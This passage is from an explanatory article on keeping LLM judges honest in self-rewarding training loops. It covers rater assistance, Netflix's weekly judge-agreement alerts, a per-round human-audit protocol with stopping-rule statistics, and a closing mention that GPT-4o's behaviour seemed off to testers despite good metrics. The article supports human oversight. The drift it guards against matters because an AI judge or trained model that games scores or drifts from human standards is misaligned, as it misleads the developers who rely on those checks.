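| People with a language model's help | 87% | 77% |
| People with a language model and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

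Help from a model added six points on objective items, where it can check facts, but only one point on subjective ones. Adding retrieved examples helped with both. Part of that gain may come from following the conventions of the people who made the trusted labels, which improves consistency but not necessarily judgement.

Helping raters makes their judgments less independent. A reasonable compromise is for raters to record a verdict, see evidence such as a source or a worked calculation, and then record a second verdict. The assistant that supplies the evidence should be a different model from the judge and should not offer an overall preference. If raters often change their verdicts after seeing the evidence, the first verdicts were probably a poor standard for that kind of task.

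The trusted labels need checking too. Luo and Gao found that their human reference needed revision. They also point out that raters can agree less with each other while their labels improve, for example when raters who had marked almost everything as free of defects start to notice real ones.

### A protocol for each round

Netflix has tested a similar routine for a judge that screens short explanations of why Netflix recommends a show. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, spread across those the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rate each one. An alert goes off if the judge's agreement with the majority verdict is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

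This allows for weeks when the material is hard, but it also lets a worse judge pass when raters disagree. If three raters score 80%, 85% and 90%, the judge needs 75%, but if they score 75%, 85% and 95%, it needs only 65%. No alert went off during a five-week test, so the response to an alert hasn't been tested in live use. Reviewers still found problems that the scores missed, including explanations that met every criterion but read oddly. This judge doesn't train the model that writes the explanations, so a judge in a self-rewarding loop would be under more optimization pressure.

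For such a loop, a workable version might run as follows:

1. **Before training**, fix the instructions, sample sizes and stopping rule, and measure how often two people agree on the starting model's answers.
2. **After each update**, draw 300 random pairs of the new model's answers to fresh prompts. Two people label each pair without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's, with the answers in random order.
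3. **Add 150 targeted pairs**, such as those on which the live and frozen judges disagree, those with newly common phrases, and replies to false claims or harmful requests. Report these separately.
4. **Re-grade the anchor set** with the current judge, and mix 30 anchor pairs, unmarked, into the raters' work to see whether their own standards have moved.
5. **Apply the stopping rule.** If the loop fails, return to the last model that passed and find the cause before training again.
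6. **If it passes**, move the new labels into the training data with extra weight, and draw a new sample next time. Keep the anchors out of training.

That comes to 780 human judgements a round, under 1% of the 83,000 or more gradings that Yuan and colleagues' model made in its second round.

The stopping rule should require evidence that the judge still agrees with people, because a small sample can easily miss a drop in agreement. To be 95% confident that agreement is above 70%, using one randomly chosen human label for each of the 300 pairs, the developer needs the judge to match at least 223 labels. A judge whose true agreement is 80% will pass about 99% of the time. If the floor is 75% instead, the judge has to match 237, and the same judge will fail in about three rounds out of ten, so a stricter floor needs a larger sample.

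Raters should also be able to pause the run by describing a concern that no score captures. OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than expert testers' sense that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off.
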